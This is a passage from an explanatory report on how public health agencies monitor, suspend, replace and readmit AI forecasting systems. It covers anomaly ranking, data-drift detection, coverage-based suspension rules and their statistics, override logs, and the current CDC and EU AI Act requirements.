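| Shortages, idle beds, complaints | Days to months | Duty officer | Investigate, and suspend if the system caused them |

Every row needs a deputy, because the people who run these systems catch the virus too.

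### Ranking anomalies in health data

The usual way to monitor incoming data is to set a threshold for each series and raise an alert when a value crosses it. With large volumes of data, this produces too many alerts to review. Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group received about 3.5 million data points a day in 2023. If 0.5% of them crossed their thresholds, the system would raise 17,500 alerts a day.

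Joshi, Townes and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams*, replaced the alerts with a ranking, so that reviewers can start at the top and stop when the items no longer look important. A stream here is one measure in one place, such as COVID-19 doctor visits in one county. The software works in four steps:

1. It predicts each day's value in a stream from the days around it, giving the nearest days the most weight.
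2. It compares the prediction with the reported value and scales the difference by how much that stream usually varies. Streams with a long history or a large population get a somewhat higher score.
3. It groups neighbouring regions, such as the counties of one state, and takes the highest score in each group on each day. It does this for the two weeks before the day in question and, for older data, the two weeks after.
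4. It pools these daily maximums and ranks every new score against them.

A value therefore ranks near the top only if it is extreme even compared with the worst values that groups of regions have recently produced. If many streams are erratic, the pool contains more high scores, so a new value has to be more extreme to rank near the top.

An older ranking method left about 14,000 data points tied for first place each day, while the new one left about 21, few enough for people to read. Delphi's experts looked at the top 20 to 25 and marked about six a day as worth investigating. They found such points about nine times as fast as volunteers who had searched the data by hand, although the experts timed themselves. In a more informative one-week comparison, experts reviewed ten random points from those the older method had tied for first, then the new method's top ten, and found four times as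 many worth investigating in the second batch.

Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, built a review tool around the ranking, with maps and filters, for up to 5 million data points a day. Over three months, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as before, when they were searching by hand, often guided by the news, and so tended to miss smaller regions. The paper's abstract describes this as a comparison with alert-based methods, but the reviewers had already given up on alerts. With thousands of alerts a day, they had been unable to tell a quiet day from a badly set threshold.

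Only a few reviewers took part, and recording events quickly doesn't show how many they missed. An agency can measure missed events by adding 20 known faults, such as a hospital that reports zero, to a copy of its data and counting how many reach the top 25.

People still have to check every item, because the software can't distinguish an outbreak from a change in definitions. The ranking's scores also did not match the experts' priorities for turning points or for trends lasting more than a week. An agency can use it to find sudden breaks but needs another method for gradual change.

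### Detecting a change in the patients

A new variant that puts younger people in hospital may never cause a spike in any data stream. To catch it, staff can compare the model's recent inputs with the data it learned from. The best evidence on this method comes from machine-learning models that made predictions about individual hospital patients at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so it applies only indirectly to epidemic forecasting.

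Waiting for accuracy to fall can take too long. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tested a model that predicted which emergency patients in Southampton would need admission. In March 2020, fewer people walked in and those who came were older, but the model's accuracy did not detectably fall for the first few weeks. Over the whole pandemic period, its AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was admitted than to one who wasn't. Average precision, another common measure, rose because a larger share of patients needed admission.

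Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, found a similar gap in 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. The AUROC of a model that read the X-rays stayed roughly flat when COVID-19 arrived. A statistical comparison of new images and model outputs with older ones detected the change, but with a delay. The comparison also needed large samples. When the researchers artificially raised the share of male patients, samples of 500 images never revealed the shift, and samples of 4,000 revealed it only after a 40% increase.

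The length of the period compared also affects whether a data shift is detected. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years revealed no shift, but comparing 14 days at a time revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. The method did not require data on which patients had died, so it could raise an alarm before anyone could calculate the model's accuracy.

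An agency can do a simple version of this monitoring with numbers it already has. Suppose people over 70 normally make up half of COVID-19 admissions, but they account for only 160 of the last 400. Chance alone would move the share by about 2.5 percentage points, so a fall to 40% is a clear signal. If a small region had 16 out of 40, the share would be the same, but chance could easily explain the fall. Small regions should therefore pool their data with similar neighbours.

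An alarm of this kind is a reason to retest the model, not to suspend it. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, published in October 2026, points out that a detectable change may not affect anything the model uses, or may affect the model without making it less accurate. It is also a mistake to assume that a model is safe because its outputs look stable. In Toronto, an upgrade to a common heart test caused no detectable shift, but changes in how often doctors ordered two other tests did cause one.

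Subasri and colleagues found that retraining the model when the monitor detected a shift worked better than retraining on a fixed timetable or not retraining at all. They report an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. A gain that large is hard to believe, since 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so only the direction of the result is useful. They also warn that a model retrained repeatedly can forget older patterns or learn from the effects of its own advice. An agency should run the retrained version alongside the old one before switching.

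### A suspension rule for forecasts

Suppose an agency suspends a model when four or more of its last 20 outcomes fall outside the 95% intervals. If each forecast misses with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least four misses is

P(4 or more) = 1 − Σ C(20, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0 to 3

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose which j forecasts miss. If the intervals really have 95% coverage, p is 0.05 and the chance is 1.6%. If their coverage is really 68%, as in EpiWorld, p is 0.32 and the chance is 92%. The table shows what happens with a stricter or looser rule.

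| Misses in 20 that trigger suspension | True coverage 95% | True coverage 85% | True coverage 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 60% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 35% | 92% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 17% | 82% |

Few real forecasts reach 95% coverage. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the coverage of the CDC's flu ensemble ranged from 89.6% for one-week forecasts in the first season to 77.9% for four-week forecasts in the second. If four misses triggered a suspension, an agency would have about a 15% chance of suspending those one-week forecasts and a 68% chance of suspending those four-week forecasts, even though the ensemble was among the best forecasts available.

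When the rule is triggered, staff should therefore compare the model with whatever would replace it. If the intervals fail but the model still has a better weighted interval score than the no-change baseline, staff can keep its central forecast and build wider intervals from its recent errors. If the model also scores worse than the baseline, the duty officer suspends it. The COVID-19 case ensemble beat the baseline overall, so the CDC could have kept a central forecast in late 2020 but should have withdrawn the intervals.

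### Why 20 forecasts may count as four

The 1.6% assumes that misses are independent, but forecasts for neighbouring regions tend to miss together. Lopez and colleagues measured how much the ensemble's scores clustered geographically and found a Moran's I of 0.36, where a value near 0 means no spatial pattern.

In the extreme case, the 20 forecasts cover five regions over four weeks, and each week's five forecasts all hit or all miss. One bad week then produces five misses and triggers a suspension. Even with true 95% coverage, the chance of at least one bad week in four is 18.5%, compared with the 1.6% chance of a suspension if the forecasts were independent.

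The agency could require misses in at least two separate weeks, which brings the false alarm rate back down to 1.4%. But if coverage is really 68%, the rule then catches the problem only 38% of the time instead of 92%, because four independent results contain less information than 20. Most real regions lie somewhere between the two cases, so the agency should replay its rule on several years of archived forecasts and count how often it would have suspended a working model.

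Forecast errors are also related from week to week. A model that misses a turning point this week will probably miss next week as well, and four-week forecasts issued a week apart cover mostly the same period. Checking the rule every week adds more chances of a false alarm.

Nobody can score a four-week forecast made on 1 March until 29 March, and late hospital reports may add another week or two. A region that issues one such forecast a week needs 23 weeks to score 20 of them, and the wave will probably be over by then.

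The duty officer should therefore apply the rule first to one-week forecasts from several regions. If those fail, the officer should suspend the model's four-week forecasts too, because Lopez and colleagues found that coverage and scores were worse at four weeks than at one. The longer forecasts may still be bad even if the one-week forecasts pass.

### Disagreement as an earlier warning

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can be measured on the day of the forecast. Memon and colleagues report that in EpiWorld this disagreement closely tracked the later errors, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match.

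To use this, an agency records the spread of its ensemble every week and finds the level that only one week in 20 has exceeded. When the spread rises above that level, the system stays in use, but the lead modeller has to explain the rise that day, and officials should avoid decisions that are hard to reverse until the next forecast.

The spread can mislead if one model is unusual. If five models predict 440, 455, 460, 475 and 900 patients, the range is 460, but four agree to within 35. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes a real case, an extremely wide interval for the state of Victoria on 15 March 2022 that came from a single, highly uncertain model. Someone should look at the separate forecasts before raising an alarm, but shouldn't dismiss an outlier too quickly, since it may come from the only model that includes a new variant.

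Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because the models usually share the same delayed data.

### Overrides, complaints and a rule run in parallel

If officials sign a short record of every decision, staff can compile the records into a log. Each entry should show the model version, the archived data, the advice, the decision and the result the system predicted for the policy that officials chose.

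A sudden rise in overrides is one of the fastest warnings of a problem. If officials normally reject two recommendations in 20 and this month reject nine in 20, they may have noticed something that the monitoring missed. Six months without an override is also worth investigating, because the reviewers may have stopped reading the recommendations.

Campbell (2026), in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, recommends logging officials' disagreements with the system and using them to retrain it. The log is a good idea, but retraining on it is risky. If officials reject strict advice because it is unpopular, the retrained system will learn to stop giving that advice, even if it was right. Staff should use the disagreements to choose which cases to investigate, and retrain the system on outcomes.

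Campbell also wants agencies to collect reports of suspected harm, as hospitals do for drugs and devices. Members of the public noticed the Immensa laboratory's false negatives before the testing programme acted, so people outside the agency should also be able to submit reports.

To find out whether the system is worth having, staff can record each week what a simple rule would have recommended. For beds or ventilators, the rule could be to divide them by population, and staff can then compare its decision loss with the system's. Suppose that over ten weeks the loss was 130 patients for the system and 110 for the rule. If the system also did worse in most of those weeks, the agency should go back to dividing by population.

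Advice on restrictions is harder to evaluate, since nobody sees the result of the policy that officials rejected. Staff can still use the log to count how often the system and the rule differ. If the two matched in 24 of 26 weeks, the system could have improved at most two decisions, and staff can examine those two closely.

### What replaces a suspended system

If the agency suspends a forecast without replacing it, officials will probably keep using the last one they received. The agency therefore needs a backup forecast that already runs every week.

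To replace the system's forecasts, the agency can use the no-change baseline, with intervals based on that baseline's past errors. Because this baseline is too low during fast growth, staff should show it beside a projection that continues the latest doubling time. In the invented region with 500 beds, officials would see projections of both 350 and 495 patients for the following week. For allocation, the agency can divide supplies in proportion to the latest corrected counts or to population. For restrictions, it can use the simple rule from the parallel run, with people reviewing each result.

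None of these helps if the fault is in the data they share with the suspended system. The agency then needs a separate data source, even if that means phoning the ten largest hospitals every morning.

One duty officer should be able to suspend a system at once, without a meeting. The officer should then tell everyone who received its output in the past month and list the decisions still in force that relied on it. The list is needed because a system that caused a shortage last week may also have been used to set next week's staffing.

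Campbell gives an invented example in which a more severe strain of flu appears and a model underestimates the demand for hospital beds. Experts catch the mistake within 48 hours and adjust the forecasts. They could do this, but they would need daily figures on how sick new patients were and someone assigned to compare them with the model's assumptions. Scoring the forecasts against actual demand would be too slow, because the model predicts demand two to four weeks ahead.

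### How a system comes back

Returning a system to use should be harder than suspending it, because the agency now has evidence against it. The developers first have to identify the cause of the failure. "Unusual conditions" is not enough of an explanation, since the next wave may be unusual too. They then have to correct the model and test it on archived data from the weeks when it failed, and from ordinary weeks in case the correction made its results there worse.

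Because the developers already know the answers for those weeks, the corrected model also has to pass a silent live run. If the agency readmits a model that misses on no more than two of 20 forecasts, a model with true coverage of 95% has a 92% chance of passing, one with 85% coverage has a 40% chance, and one with 68% coverage has a 2% chance. Since a model with 85% coverage could well pass, the agency should keep checking the model closely after readmitting it. The forecasts should come from several weeks and from regions that don't share a wave, for the same reason as before.

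Two people should approve readmitting a suspended model, including one who doesn't work with the developers. If the model fails again for the same reason, the agency should retire it. Campbell recommends setting the criteria for retirement and planning the transition in advance, which is easier before anyone's reputation is at stake.

### What current rules require

Official requirements cover the general duty to monitor AI systems much better than the decision to suspend them. In March 2026, the CDC published an AI strategy for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, its four pillars are adoption, governance and public trust, data platforms, and workforce training. In the strategy, the agency promises oversight in proportion to risk and says it will explore AI agents.

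The CDC had also issued guidance on agentic research tools, which carry out several research steps on their own and write reports with citations. Under the guidance, subject experts should review the results for accuracy, scientific integrity, privacy and security. That is sensible for a single report, but reviewing outputs one at a time is a poor way to notice that a forecaster's coverage has fallen from 95% to 80%. ExecutiveGov's account of the two documents gives no error level at which staff must stop using a tool.

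Campbell's framework is closer to what an agency needs. It has six phases: defining the problem, developing and validating the model, integrating it into existing work, deploying it in an emergency, monitoring and adapting it, and evaluating it afterwards. It includes live dashboards with automatic alerts when performance falls. But it is only a proposal for American governments and has no legal force, and each agency would have to set its own alert thresholds.

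Two physicians, Terry Adirim and Amy Molten, called for stronger rules in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2026. They argued that health agencies are adopting AI tools while regulation and validation standards are fragmented, according to CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*. Many of their examples are chatbots and health apps, but their demand for separate validation in each population also applies to forecasts. If 90% of a model's forecasts are for cities, with 95% coverage, and 10% are for rural areas, with 65% coverage, the overall coverage is 92%. A suspension rule based only on overall coverage would probably never protect the rural areas.

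The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, and its strictest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the stand-alone high-risk uses, and epidemic forecasting is not among them, so a system that only predicts how many beds a region will need is probably not high-risk.

The list includes some related uses, such as triaging emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, and assessing the health risk posed by a person entering the country. A machine-learning version of the African triage tool would probably count. It is less clear whether Greece's border-testing system would, because it estimated risk for groups of travellers but used the estimates to pick individuals for testing.

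Even those duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

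From then on, under Article 26 of the Act, an authority that uses a high-risk system will have to monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the authority has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the regulator. The article doesn't specify how many missed forecasts or misallocated beds would count as such a reason, so each authority will have to write its own rule.
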